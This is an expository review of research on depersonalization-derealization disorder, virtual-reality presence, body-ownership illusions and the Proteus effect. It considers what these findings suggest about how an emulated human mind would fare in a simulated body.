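*Depersonalization/Derealization Disorder*, by the psychiatrist David Spiegel, sets out the American diagnostic criteria. The patient has persistent or repeated episodes, knows that the experiences aren't literally true, and suffers significant distress or has trouble at work or with other people. Doctors must also rule out other explanations, such as seizures, drug use or panic disorder. A faulty body simulation would count as one of those other explanations, but an emulated person might feel the same as someone with the disorder.

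People with depersonalization disorder know that their experiences aren't literally true, which distinguishes the disorder from psychosis. A patient may say that a street looks like a stage set without believing that it is one. This criterion would need rewording for an emulated person, whose street really would be artificial.

Spiegel reports that 25 to 75 percent of people have at least one brief episode of depersonalization in their lives, but only about 1 to 2 percent ever meet the criteria for the disorder. The disorder begins at 16 on average, and only 5 percent of cases start after 25. Patients have often been through severe stress, especially emotional abuse or neglect in childhood. Anxiety, depression, money trouble, cannabis, ketamine and hallucinogens can trigger an episode.

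Sources describe the course of depersonalization disorder differently. Spiegel writes that symptoms usually come and go, though in some patients they stay constant for decades. According to *Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli*, most chronic cases are continuous with little fluctuation and typically resist treatment. The disorder can also dull pain, thirst and hunger. If an emulated person never felt hungry, engineers might therefore look for a missing signal in the body simulation even though the cause was depersonalization.

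Many patients can still reason and work. Spiegel notes that even persistent symptoms may do little harm to people who can keep their minds busy. Others become disabled by the estrangement or by the anxiety and depression that come with it. Many patients also find their memories distant and hard to recall clearly.

### Two explanations

In 1998 the psychiatrists Mauricio Sierra and German Berrios proposed that depersonalization is a built-in response to extreme anxiety. *Depersonalization Disorder* (Michal, Koechel and colleagues, 2013) explains that, under this model, the front of the brain suppresses the limbic areas, which are central to emotion, while the person stays highly alert. This might help someone climb calmly out of a wrecked car. If the suppression doesn't lift, they still perceive the world accurately but feel no emotional response to it.

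Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson (2022), in *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder*, build on the predictive theory of interoception and attribute the feelings of unreality to a problem in how the brain predicts the body's internal signals.

If Sierra and Berrios are right, the main danger to an emulated person is terror, and a crude simulated body matters mostly if it frightens them. If Gatus and colleagues are right, a simulated heart that never matches what the brain expects could cause depersonalization by itself.

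### Tests of emotional suppression

Emotional arousal makes people sweat, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. The suppression account predicts that depersonalized people will respond weakly to upsetting things. *Neurovisceral phenotypes in the expression of psychiatric symptoms* describes an early observation by Lader and Wing, who were recording two patients with panic disorder when both became depersonalized. The patients' skin had conducted well while they panicked, but during depersonalization its resistance rose and the usual fluctuations disappeared.

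*Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self* compared patients with healthy people on nine measures of skin response. The patients were significantly less reactive on five measures and less reactive, but not significantly, on the other four. The nine measures overlap because they are three kinds of reading, each taken during three periods of the same session.

Michal and colleagues played pleasant, unpleasant and neutral sounds to 22 patients with the disorder and to 15 other psychiatric patients who were about equally anxious and depressed. The depersonalized patients' skin responded more strongly, although the researchers had expected weak responses here too. These patients still rated the unpleasant sounds as more neutral than the comparison patients did, by about 0.8 standard deviations. The choice of comparison group may have exaggerated the difference in skin responses, since depressed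 people often respond weakly, and the depersonalized patients' responses were closer to those of healthy people.

So the body can apparently react to a scream much as usual while the person finds the scream less unpleasant than others would. If that is typical of the disorder, a simulated heart that raced at the right moments would not guarantee that an emulated person felt afraid.

### Tests of bodily sensing

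If people feel disembodied because signals from inside the body don't get through, they should be bad at sensing their own heartbeat. Michal, Reuchlein and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy* with 24 patients and 26 healthy people. The patients had been ill for about eight years on average and scored 143 out of 290 on a depersonalization questionnaire, compared with 6 for the healthy group.

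In one task, people counted their heartbeats, without taking their pulse, over intervals of 20 to 75 seconds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect count, the patients averaged 0.69 and the healthy people 0.71. In another task, they heard a series of tones and judged whether the tones were in time with their heartbeat or late. The researchers scored this as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where a hit means correctly calling the tones synchronous, a false alarm means calling late tones synchronous, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a score of 0. The patients scored 0.35 and the healthy people 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The most severely depersonalized patients were no worse at either task than the others.

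This counts against the simple idea that patients feel disembodied because they can't sense their bodies. But the tasks are crude. Neither group did much better than chance on the tone task, and a good guess can raise a score on the counting task. Michal and colleagues accept that they could have missed a small difference, but doubt that a small one could explain such overwhelming experiences.

However, Schäflein, Sattel and colleagues (2018) found in *Disconnected* that 18 patients with various dissociative disorders did the counting task less accurately than 18 healthy people. Dissociative disorders are a broader group of illnesses that disrupt the normal unity of memory, feeling and self. The single patient in *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?*, who did have depersonalization-derealization disorder, also did worse than healthy people.

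Another test doesn't rely on people noticing their heartbeat. Moffatt, Roel Lesur and colleagues (2025), in *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration*, explain that a sudden noise normally startles people less when it arrives just as the heart is signalling to the brain. In earlier research, patients with a dissociative disorder showed no such reduction, which suggests that the heart's signals have less effect on their brains. The predictive account could accommodate both this result and normal heartbeat counting, because it concerns how the brain uses a signal as well as whether the person can report it. But these studies compare sick and healthy people, so none of them shows that a faulty signal came before the illness.

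### Whether virtual reality causes the symptoms

Headset experiments are better suited to finding causes because the experimenter decides when exposure starts. Brown University's *VR and Reality Dissociation* describes a 2010 study in which Aardema and colleagues tested 30 people and found more dissociative experiences after virtual reality.

van Heugten–van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Body Experience in Virtual Reality Induces Acute Dissociation*, went further and tried to produce the state on purpose. At a museum open day, they fitted 25 people with headsets showing live video from a camera about three metres in front of them, so that they saw themselves from outside. One experimenter touched the person's shoulder while another touched the matching spot below the camera. Within five minutes, dissociation scores had risen in most people. But one of the questions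 whose answers changed most asked whether they felt as if they were looking at things from outside their body, and in a sense they were. The experiment also had no comparison group, and the researchers did not follow people up later.

*Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022) describes a more careful trial by Peckmann, Kannen and colleagues. They randomly assigned 80 healthy people to play *Skyrim* for half an hour in a headset or on an ordinary screen. Symptoms rose in both groups, and more in the headset group, but stayed below the level that would worry a clinician and were no longer evident a day later. In *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming*, several people new to headsets said they felt detached for an hour or two after using them.

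The symptoms don't seem to build up with heavy use. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023), in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, surveyed 754 users and found no linear relationship between symptoms and time spent in virtual reality over the previous six months. Symptoms were more common among newer users and those with longer sessions. This could mean that people get used to headsets, or that those who felt worst stopped using them and so weren't surveyed.

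These after-effects are a limited guide to life in a simulation, because Peckmann's players rated their symptoms after taking the headset off, and an emulated person would have no headset to take off. The symptoms may come from the contrast on returning to the ordinary world. Poor simulation quality does not seem to be the cause, since the headset group found the game more real than the screen group did, and Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann found more symptoms in users who felt more strongly that the virtual body was theirs.

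Moffatt's experiment is more useful here because it introduced a specific fault. Healthy volunteers wore a headset showing live video of their own arm while they or a researcher brushed it for a minute. In some trials, the video lagged a further second behind the touch. In those trials, the 87 people in the analysis felt less strongly that their body was their own and found their surroundings less real. Calculated from the published statistics, the average rise in disownership was about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, and the average rise in derealization was about 1.2 times, both large effects. In a separate task with shorter lags, up to about 0.6 seconds, the feeling of being in one's own body weakened as the lag increased.

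People who had more depersonalization in everyday life tended to react more strongly to the lag, but this explained only 12 percent of the variation in reactions. The sensitivity of the inner ear's balance system may explain some of the rest. HearingTracker's *Depersonalisation/derealisation in virtual reality is associated with vestibular sensitivity* summarizes research linking this sensitivity to symptoms in virtual reality.

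An overloaded body simulation might lag by a second, and in this experiment a one-second lag caused feelings of unreality in healthy people with no history of psychiatric illness. But a minute of exposure is too short to show whether they would have adapted, or whether the feelings would have continued after the lag ended.

### Would a crude body cause the disorder?

There are obvious reasons to expect depersonalization in an emulated person. A crude simulated heart might keep beating steadily through a fright, so the person would feel afraid without a racing pulse. Touch might lag behind sight, and the person would know that their hands were simulated.

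That last point is probably the weakest. *Presence Is Reality* describes an experiment in which men felt that a virtual woman's body was their own, although they knew they were in virtual reality. Patients with the disorder know that the world is real, but it feels unreal to them. Evidently, feeling doesn't have to match belief in either direction. Knowing that they are simulated might still harm emulated people by giving them unusually good reasons to brood over their own existence. Some patients obsess about whether they exist, and therapists think that this sort of detached self-observation keeps the symptoms going.

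A lack of bodily feedback is a more plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. No one has held a healthy person's heartbeat steady and watched for depersonalization, and Michal's patients felt detached even though their skin reacted. Conflict between the senses has the best support. The evidence comes from Moffatt's experiment and from vestibular patients, whose false balance signals conflict with what they see and feel.

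However, people can lose most of their bodily signals and still function. Waterman has lived for decades without touch or proprioception below the neck, and most of the locked-in patients who answered Bruno's survey called themselves happy. These cases are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because people with depersonalization can also hold jobs and run businesses. Asking patients who have lost bodily signals whether they feel unreal would be better. *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests* reports answers to such questions from people who had lost limbs and had phantom pain. Before treatment, about a third said that their surroundings seemed strange and unreal, and more than half reported numbed emotions. Those are large shares, but most of the patients still found the world around them real, and those with a symptom did not necessarily have the disorder.

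Fear triggers depersonalization more strongly than a faulty body has yet been shown to. Van Heugten–van der Kloet and colleagues cite estimates that 31 to 66 percent of people feel depersonalization or derealization during a traumatic event. An emulated person might wake to learn that their original body was dead, that friends had died, and that strangers could switch them off. Even a perfect simulated body wouldn't prevent a reaction to that. If the person felt depersonalized, it would be hard to tell whether the shock or the simulated body was responsible, although engineers could vary the lag or the heartbeat and ask whether the feeling changed.

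Brief feelings of unreality therefore seem likely in a simulated body with badly timed signals. The chronic disorder is much harder to predict. It usually begins in adolescence and often follows childhood trauma, so a psychologically stable 50-year-old might be fairly resistant to it, but nobody has ever had all their bodily signals replaced at once.

### Other ways a mind could fail

A blank environment, like those in the deprivation experiments, is more likely to cause hallucinations than a poorly simulated body is. An emulated person with working eyes and a furnished room should be at much lower risk. However, Moffatt and colleagues cite analyses that link dissociation to hallucinations and delusions, and report that people at risk of psychosis are more likely to develop it if they also dissociate.

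Delirium is sudden confusion in which the person can't keep their attention on anything. Illness and drugs are common causes, so if an emulation became delirious, the first things to check would be the simulated chemistry and the brain model itself. Delirium would be dangerous but easy to notice, because someone with it can't hold a sensible conversation for long, let alone do research.

Depression is the most serious alternative to depersonalization as a predicted outcome. Confinement, a wrong hormone level or grief for a lost life might be enough to cause it, even if the simulated limbs and senses had no faults. It also often accompanies depersonalization. In Michal's heartbeat study, 16 of the 24 depersonalized patients also had major depression. But the severity of their depression did not correlate with the severity of their depersonalization, so a questionnaire about low mood could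 miss a badly depersonalized person. Over months in a dull virtual office, depression seems at least as likely as depersonalization, and an emulated person could easily have both.

If engineers left out part of the simulated body to save computing power, the emulated person might feel phantom pain, which is pain in a missing limb. A simulated leg that sends normal signals should reduce that risk, though nobody can test this in a person who has lost every original nerve. Pain and detachment occurred together in the patients with phantom pain, and both may respond to signals from elsewhere in the body. After the caloric test of the inner ear, the share of patients reporting numbed emotions fell from 59 to 38 percent. An emulated person would probably complain at once about pain, but not about detachment.

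What sets depersonalization apart is that it can arise when the simulation mostly works, and can leave the person able to do their job.

### Reversing the state, and noticing it

Doctors have no reliable treatment for depersonalization. *The Treatment of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* (2024), a systematic review, calls the research inadequate. Spiegel writes that no drug has clearly proved effective, although antidepressants or the epilepsy drug lamotrigine may help some patients, perhaps by treating accompanying anxiety or depression. Several kinds of psychotherapy help some people.

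Some of the techniques rely on the body. Therapists may ask a patient to hold a piece of ice or listen to loud music, to bring attention back to the senses. In their 2013 experiment, Michal and colleagues asked patients to attend to the sensations of breathing while they listened to the sounds. Depersonalization was 0.65 standard deviations lower than during ordinary listening. The experiment didn't compare mindful breathing with another exercise, and it measured only the immediate effect. An emulated person with no breath and no sense of cold couldn't use the breathing exercise or the ice. A minimal body might therefore help to cause depersonalization and also remove some of the ways to relieve it.

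Sharper graphics alone might not help much. *Lifting the veil* found that people with derealization could still judge the realness of individual images normally, even though the world as a whole felt wrong to them.

Spiegel reports that many patients recover completely from depersonalization, especially if the symptoms haven't lasted long or came from a stress that has passed. According to the Vestibular Disorders Association's summary, a 2026 review by Cento, Gammeri and colleagues found that feelings of unreality sometimes eased as people recovered from inner-ear injuries. Engineers could correct a lag in a simulated hand far more easily than a surgeon can repair an ear. They would have reason to do it quickly, because fixing the hand might not end depersonalization that has become chronic.

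Depersonalization in an emulated mind could go unnoticed, since doctors often miss it in living patients. Michal, Adler and colleagues (2016) point out in *A case series of 223 patients with depersonalization-derealization syndrome* that surveys suggest the condition is about as common as anorexia, yet German health records show it at a rate below the threshold for a rare disease. Patients who say they feel nothing can still smile and frown as usual, so their facial expressions don't reveal the condition.

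Depersonalization would be especially easy to overlook in an emulated researcher. Absorbing work tends to make the symptoms less noticeable, so the researcher might seem best around colleagues and get worse when alone with nothing to do. If the researcher remarked that nothing around them felt real, a colleague might take it as a plain description of a virtual office. The researcher might also judge a danger correctly but feel less alarm than it deserved, since Michal's patients found unpleasant sounds less unpleasant than the other patients did. Nobody knows whether reduced alarm would change the researcher's decisions.

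## Virtual-reality experiments on presence and body ownership

Depersonalization takes away feelings that most people hardly notice, such as being in a place and having a body. Virtual-reality researchers try to produce these feelings with artificial scenes and bodies, and their experiments give some idea of which signals matter most.

### Being there, and feeling that events are real

In *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, the computer scientist Mel Slater (2009) divides presence into "place illusion", the feeling of being in the depicted place, and "plausibility illusion", the feeling that the events there are really happening. The person still knows that neither is true. Slater argues that people who have both illusions will respond realistically to what happens around them. *A Separate Reality*, which updates the theory, adds the feeling of owning the virtual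 body as a third key illusion.

Place illusion depends on what Slater calls sensorimotor contingencies, the rules that link how people move to what they then perceive. *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence* gives the example of bending down and turning the head to see underneath something. In Slater's theory, picture quality matters less than the response to head and body movement, because even a crude picture follows these rules if it shifts correctly when the viewer bends down, while a photorealistic one that stays still breaks them.

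The evidence linking sensorimotor contingencies to presence is weaker than one might expect. In *The Role of Sensorimotor Contingencies and Eye Scanpath Entropy in Presence*, Küçüktütüncü, Macia-Varela and colleagues, including Slater, acknowledge that despite numerous studies, the link had only anecdotal support before their own experiment with 26 people.

For a virtual scene to seem plausible, events in it have to respond to the person or concern them in some way, and the scene has to fit what they would expect. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes three experiments in which the virtual characters sometimes looked at the participant. A string quartet seemed more plausible when the musicians occasionally glanced up, as did a group of refugees waiting on a beach for a boat when they returned the participant's glances. Participants walking in a crowd to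 a concert also preferred not to be ignored.

If Slater is right, engineers with little computing power should reduce visual detail before allowing lag. They should also be wary of putting an emulated person in an empty office. The person might strongly feel that they were in the room, but that nothing in it was really happening, which sounds a lot like derealization.

### From a rubber hand to a whole body

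The best-known experiment on body ownership is the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen reported in 1998 and which needs no headset. A person sits at a table with one hand hidden behind a screen and a rubber hand in view, where their own hand could plausibly be. An experimenter strokes both hands at the same time and in the same places. Most people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs and that the touch comes from it, often within 10 to 15 seconds, according to *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson, 2022). As a control, the experimenter strokes the two hands out of sync, which weakens or eliminates the illusion.

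Researchers usually ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". They may also ask people to locate their hidden hand. People tend to place it too close to the rubber one, an error called proprioceptive drift. A third method is to threaten the rubber hand with a knife and measure how much the person sweats.

*The perspectives of mapping and monitoring of the sense of self* describes the method Lenggenhager and colleagues used in 2007 to extend the illusion to whole bodies. The participant wears a headset and sees their own back, as if it were two metres in front of them. An experimenter strokes their real back, and the headset shows the strokes either immediately or half a second late. When the strokes match, people identify more with the body in front. If they then walk to where they think they were standing, they stop too close to where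 that body appeared.

Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke (2009), in *Keeping in Touch with One's Self*, used the same view but attached four vibrators, each paired with a light, to each person's back. People had to say quickly whether a vibration was high or low on their back while ignoring the lights. Their responses indicated that they felt the touches shifted towards the body they could see.

An emulated person would look out through the simulated body's eyes. Petkova and Ehrsson (2008), in *If I Were You*, gave people this kind of view of a mannequin's body. They mounted two cameras at the mannequin's eyes, facing down, and connected them to a headset, so that wearers who looked down saw its torso where their own should have been. People agreed that the mannequin's body felt like theirs after two minutes of matching strokes to both abdomens, but not after mismatched strokes.

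Petkova and Ehrsson then tried to rule out other explanations. Ten people sweated more when a knife moved across the mannequin's abdomen after matching strokes than after mismatched ones, and more than when a spoon touched it. In another 13 people, matching strokes to the hands alone strengthened the reaction to a knife at the abdomen, so ownership had spread to the rest of the body. Matching strokes had no such effect when a green box of the same size replaced the mannequin.

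Their last experiment put the cameras on an experimenter's head. Twenty participants faced the experimenter, saw themselves from the front, and shook what looked like their own hand. When the two squeezed hands in time with each other, participants reacted more to a knife near the experimenter's wrist than to one near their own. One participant remarked, "I was shaking hands with myself!" The samples in these experiments were small, but the results agree with each other and with what participants said.

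Matching strokes turned out to be less important once people could move their heads. Slater, Spanlang and colleagues (2010), in *First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality*, put 24 men in a virtual room where a woman was stroking a seated girl's shoulder, and varied three things independently:

- Half the men saw the room through the girl's eyes, and half from a position beside her.
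- For half of them, the girl's head moved with their own, which they could see in a mirror.
- Half felt a touch on their real shoulder in time with the woman's strokes, and half felt it out of time.

After about seven minutes the view rose to the ceiling, and the woman slapped the girl. People's hearts tend to slow briefly when they see something unpleasant. The slowing was greater in the men who had earlier looked through the girl's eyes, and neither touch nor head movement significantly affected it. Viewpoint also had the clearest effect on the men's questionnaire answers. Matching touch had a weaker effect, and matching head movement mainly made them identify more with the girl's reflection. Only three men experienced each combination of viewpoint, touch and head movement, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of touch or movement.

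Slater and colleagues suspect that head tracking explains the difference from the mannequin experiments, in which the cameras were fixed and people had to keep their heads still. People who look down, see a body where theirs should be, and see the view change properly as they turn may feel that the body is theirs without being stroked with a brush.

*Anorexia Nervosa, Body Image Perception and Virtual Reality Therapeutic Applications* describes an experiment by Rubo and colleagues in which matching touch did not strengthen people's already strong reports of owning the virtual body. However, people with a fatter virtual body kept further from the laboratory walls if touch had matched. Touch may therefore help the brain learn a new body's dimensions even when it doesn't make the body feel more like one's own. How people move around the virtual environment seems to matter less. *Functional sufficiency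 in VR* (2026) reports that studies using a first-person view have found no difference in embodiment between methods such as real walking and walking in place.

A body can also be the wrong size and still feel like one's own. In *Being Barbie*, people felt that they owned a doll's body, and most didn't realize how small it was. They felt that they were in a giant's world, where a pencil looked enormous. If engineers got the scale of a simulated body wrong, the emulated person might think that the surroundings, rather than the body, were the wrong size.

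These are some of the most striking results in the field, and the average result is weaker. Mottelson, Muresan and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Body Ownership Illusions*, reviewed 111 papers and found that virtual bodies generally produce a modest sense of ownership and a slightly higher sense of agency, but that the research lacked statistical power. *Human bodies in virtual worlds* (2025) reports that changing how closely the virtual body matched the real one significantly affected indirect measures, such as sweating and drift, in only 9 of 19 experiments.

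### Delays that weaken ownership and agency

The sense of body ownership weakens gradually as the delay between seen and felt touch grows. In *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022) tapped people's real hands and a rubber hand either together or up to half a second apart. People said the rubber hand felt like theirs in 94 percent of trials when the taps were simultaneous, and in about 20 percent when the taps were half a second apart. Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), summarizing earlier experiments in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, put the limit on this delay at about 200 to 300 milliseconds.

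Much smaller delays can still affect which of two rubber hands feels more like a person's own. In *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception* (Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues, 2025), robots tapped a person's hidden hand and two rubber hands. One rubber hand was tapped in time with the real hand, and the other between 18 and 150 milliseconds out of time. People chose the synchronous hand as feeling more like their own more often than chance when the other was 31 milliseconds out, but not when it was 18 milliseconds out. A 31-millisecond delay seems to weaken ownership slightly but doesn't abolish it. These results don't establish the smallest delay that people consciously notice.

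Late movement affects ownership more than agency. Forster, Karimpur and Fiehler (2022), in *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence*, had people kick virtual soap bubbles while trackers followed their arms, feet and torso. In some rounds the virtual body moved a third of a second late, but the view still followed the person's head without delay. The published model implies these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6:

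| Feeling | Body moves in time | Body moves a third of a second late |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Agency | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Presence | 5.4 | 4.6 |

People still felt largely in control of the body, though it no longer felt much like theirs. Presence fell only slightly, which fits Slater's theory, since the view kept up with their head movements. An emulated person with a lagging body might similarly control it well enough to get a lot done without feeling that it was really theirs.

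Timing matters even for the heartbeat, which people rarely notice. In 2013 Jane Aspell, Lukas Heydrich and colleagues showed people their own backs through a headset, surrounded by an outline that sometimes flashed in time with their heartbeat. The researchers didn't tell them about this link. When the flashes matched their heartbeats, people identified more with the body they saw and felt closer to where it stood. Touches on their backs also seemed to shift towards that body.

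This suggests that the brain compares what it sees with signals from the heart. The participants' hearts were beating normally, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if those signals were wrong. Engineers could still use the method to test an emulated person. If it made no difference whether the flashes matched the simulated heartbeat, they might suspect that the brain model wasn't using that heartbeat properly.

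### Ownership as an inference about one source

The effects of distance and delay make sense if the brain is working out whether the body it sees and the body it feels are the same thing. Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. The brain starts with a prior, which is how probable it considers a single source before it has any evidence. It then adjusts that probability according to how well sight and feeling agree in place and time. For place alone, the calculation is

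chance of one source = (prior × S) ÷ (prior × S + (1 − prior) × D)

where S is how likely the gap between the seen and felt hands would be if there were one hand, and D is how likely it would be if there were two.

Suppose a person sees a hand 30 cm from where they feel their own, and the prior probability that the two are the same hand is 0.5. If they are separate hands, the felt one is equally likely to be anywhere along a 100 cm stretch, so the probability density D is 0.01 per centimetre. If they are the same hand, the whole gap must come from sensory error. Suppose the typical error is 1 cm for vision and 5 cm for the sense of limb position. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, their variances add up to 1² + 5² = 26, for a standard deviation of 5.1 cm. A 30 cm gap is almost six times that, and the probability that the two are the same hand is about one in four million.

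If the sense of limb position instead has a typical error of 15 cm, the variance is 1² + 15² = 226, and S is 0.00362 per centimetre. The 0.5s cancel out, so the chance of one source is 0.00362 ÷ (0.00362 + 0.01), or about 27 percent. A person with a vaguer sense of their body therefore accepts a wrong body more easily.

The same formula gives these results for other gaps:

| Gap between seen and felt hand | Limb-position error of 5 cm | Limb-position error of 15 cm |
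|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 89% | 73% |
| 10 cm | 53% | 68% |
| 30 cm | near 0% | 27% |

In the top row, where the hand is exactly where it should be, the person with vaguer proprioception is less sure that the hand is theirs. Crude proprioception might therefore make an emulated person tolerant of errors in their simulated body, but also prevent any body from feeling entirely like their own. The numbers are invented and are meant only to show the pattern.

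Samad and colleagues' model also predicted that the illusion could occur without any stroking if the two hands were close enough, which most researchers had thought impossible. Samad's team showed 63 students a rubber hand in a natural position, and 73 percent agreed that it felt like theirs before anyone touched it. In a second experiment, they threatened the rubber hand with scissors. People sweated 0.88 standard deviations more when the hand was in a natural position than when it hung from a shelf.

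Chancel and colleagues tested whether people accept a rubber hand more readily when sensory signals are vaguer, though they used augmented-reality glasses to add noise to vision instead of making proprioception less precise. With taps half a second apart, people accepted the rubber hand in 10 to 13 percent of trials when the view was clear and in 26 to 29 percent when it was noisiest. A model that took this uncertainty into account fitted the answers better than one with a fixed cut-off. The best-fitting prior averaged 0.80, so people seem to start out inclined to accept a hand in a plausible place. With that prior, the 27 percent in the example would rise to 59 percent.

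### How much of the illusion is suggestion

Most of these experiments rely on what people say they feel, and people can often guess what they are supposed to feel. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, argue that this may explain much of the rubber hand illusion. They propose that suggestible people unknowingly create the expected experience, as they do under hypnosis.

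In one study, 353 students took a test of hypnotizability and underwent the rubber hand procedure. In the 124 who received no hints about what to expect, average agreement with statements about the illusion was 0.9 after matching strokes to the real and rubber hands and −0.7 after mismatched ones, on a scale from −3 to 3. This difference was large, at 0.89 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. The effect on drift, the shift in where students felt their real hand to be, was only about half a centimetre, or 0.20 standard deviations. Across the whole sample, more hypnotizable students reported a stronger illusion. Hypnotizability explained 9 percent of the variation in reports after matching strokes and 2 percent of the variation in drift. It also predicted reports after mismatched strokes, which are supposed to produce little or no illusion.

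Ehrsson and colleagues reanalysed the data and disagreed. Hypnotizability did not predict how much matching strokes strengthened the illusion compared with mismatched ones, and even the least suggestible quarter of the students reported the illusion. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020), in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, had found a similar pattern in 40 people. Highly hypnotizable participants reported more ownership overall than the rest, but the timing of the strokes made a similar difference in both groups. In another reanalysis of the data from the 353 students, Slater and Ehrsson estimated that timing mattered two to three times as much as either hypnotizability or expectations.

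In *Reply to*, a response to Ehrsson's group, Lush and Seth (2022) object that mismatched strokes are not a fair control, because people expect a stronger illusion when the strokes match, whether or not they are suggestible. Those who can't create the experience may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Lush and Seth's separate analysis of the statement about owning the hand predicted that only the most hypnotizable 31 percent would agree with it even slightly.

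Forster and colleagues showed videos of the bubble-kicking task to 111 other people, who correctly predicted that a delayed virtual body would reduce ownership, agency and presence. They expected ownership to fall by 1.6 points, but it actually fell by 2.5. Expectations could therefore explain the direction of the change, but less easily its size.

Lanfranco's experiment is harder to explain by suggestion. When the researchers turned the rubber hands by 90 degrees, so that they could hardly belong to the participant, people no longer chose the synchronous hand more often than chance. The timing of the taps hadn't changed, so anyone trying to please the experimenter could still have picked the synchronous hand. Suggestion seems more likely to inflate people's reports than to produce the whole illusion, although Lush and Seth had argued in 2022 that forced choices are no more resistant to expectations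 than questionnaires are, and participants might have guessed that a twisted hand shouldn't feel like theirs.

Expectations affected deprivation symptoms in Orne and Scheibe's experiment, and they could matter for an emulated person too. Telling someone before a scan that their new body will feel alien might help make it feel that way.

### The body that volunteers keep

All these people, like the volunteers in the deprivation experiments, still had a real body that supplied balance, breath and a heartbeat. Petkova and Ehrsson chose a mannequin because another person's small involuntary movements, such as breathing, would not have matched the participant's. Lanfranco's participants wiggled their fingers between trials to break the illusion.

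A volunteer's real body may also help create the illusion. The volunteer already feels that they have a body, and the experiment only changes which one they take to be theirs. If they reject the virtual body, they still have their own. An emulated person who could see a simulated body but felt almost nothing from inside it would have no felt body to match with the one they saw, and none to return to. Virtual-reality experiments show that little is needed to redirect ownership, often within a few minutes, but they cannot show the minimum needed to sustain it in someone who has no other body.

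## Experiments on whether a different body changes behaviour and attitudes

Volunteers can come to feel within minutes that an avatar, the figure that represents them in a virtual world, is their own body. Their behaviour or attitudes may then shift to fit what the avatar's appearance suggests. Yee and Bailenson of Stanford University named this shift the Proteus effect in 2007. An emulated person's only body would be an avatar, so the effect is relevant to whether their character and values would stay stable.

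### Attractive and tall avatars

*A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) describes the two original experiments. In the first, Yee and Bailenson gave people an attractive, average or unattractive avatar and had them look at it in a virtual mirror for about a minute. Each person then met one of the researchers' assistants in the virtual room. People with attractive avatars stood closer to the assistant and revealed more about themselves.

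In the second experiment, the participant's avatar was shorter than, taller than, or the same height as the helper's. The two took turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and if one refused the other's offer, neither got anything. People with taller avatars proposed splits that favoured themselves more. Those with shorter avatars were more willing to accept a bad deal.

Tall and good-looking people might act confidently because others defer to them. Yee and Bailenson ruled this out by always showing the helper an average face and an avatar of equal height. An emulated person's colleagues would see and respond to their actual avatar, which could add to the effect.

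In *The proteus effect*, Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009) found that the effect of a taller avatar also carried over into later face-to-face meetings. Outside the laboratory, they found that the height and looks of people's characters in an online game predicted how well they played. The game evidence is weaker, because players usually choose their own characters, and ambitious players may prefer tall ones.

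### Why a body might change behaviour

Yee and Bailenson's main explanation was self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972. Bem proposed that when people are unsure what they feel, they work it out from outward signs, as an observer would. In a 1966 experiment, men looking at a picture of a woman heard a faked heartbeat speed up, believed it was their own, and concluded that they found her more attractive. Someone who sees that they are tall might similarly conclude that they are confident.

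Peña and colleagues thought priming was enough to explain the effect. Priming means that seeing something brings related ideas to mind, which then influence behaviour. In their experiments, people whose avatars wore black cloaks had more aggressive intentions than those with white ones, and avatars in Ku Klux Klan robes led people to write more aggressive stories. If priming were the whole explanation, seeing a poster of a tall person should change behaviour as much as having a tall body.

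In a 2009 experiment by Yee and Bailenson, some people saw their attractive or unattractive avatar move with them in a virtual mirror, while others watched a recording of it. Everyone then chose possible dating partners from photographs. People with attractive avatars chose more attractive partners, but only if they had used the mirror.

Experiments on walking speed are also evidence against simple priming. In a famous study, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. A later team reproduced this only when the experimenters timing the walkers expected them to be slow. But Reinhard and colleagues found that people walked more slowly after using an elderly avatar, in an experiment designed to exclude such expectations.

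A third explanation combines the other two. Ratan and colleagues propose that using an avatar links a person's ideas about it to their ideas about themselves, so the effect should grow as people identify with the avatar more closely. In one of their experiments, the avatar's gender affected people's performance on a maths task more if they had customized the avatar than if they had received a generic one.

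None of these explanations is firmly established. Martin Coesel and colleagues point out that Bem's theory is about people observing their own behaviour, and being tall isn't behaviour. They also describe an experiment in which creative-looking avatars made people more creative at brainstorming, but people's judgements of how creative their avatar was did not explain the improvement.

If identification matters most, the effect could be stronger in an emulated person than in any laboratory experiment, because that person would control one body all day and have no other. If Bem was right, the effect should be weak wherever the person is already sure of their views, since someone with firm moral convictions, for example, has little need to infer them from how they look.

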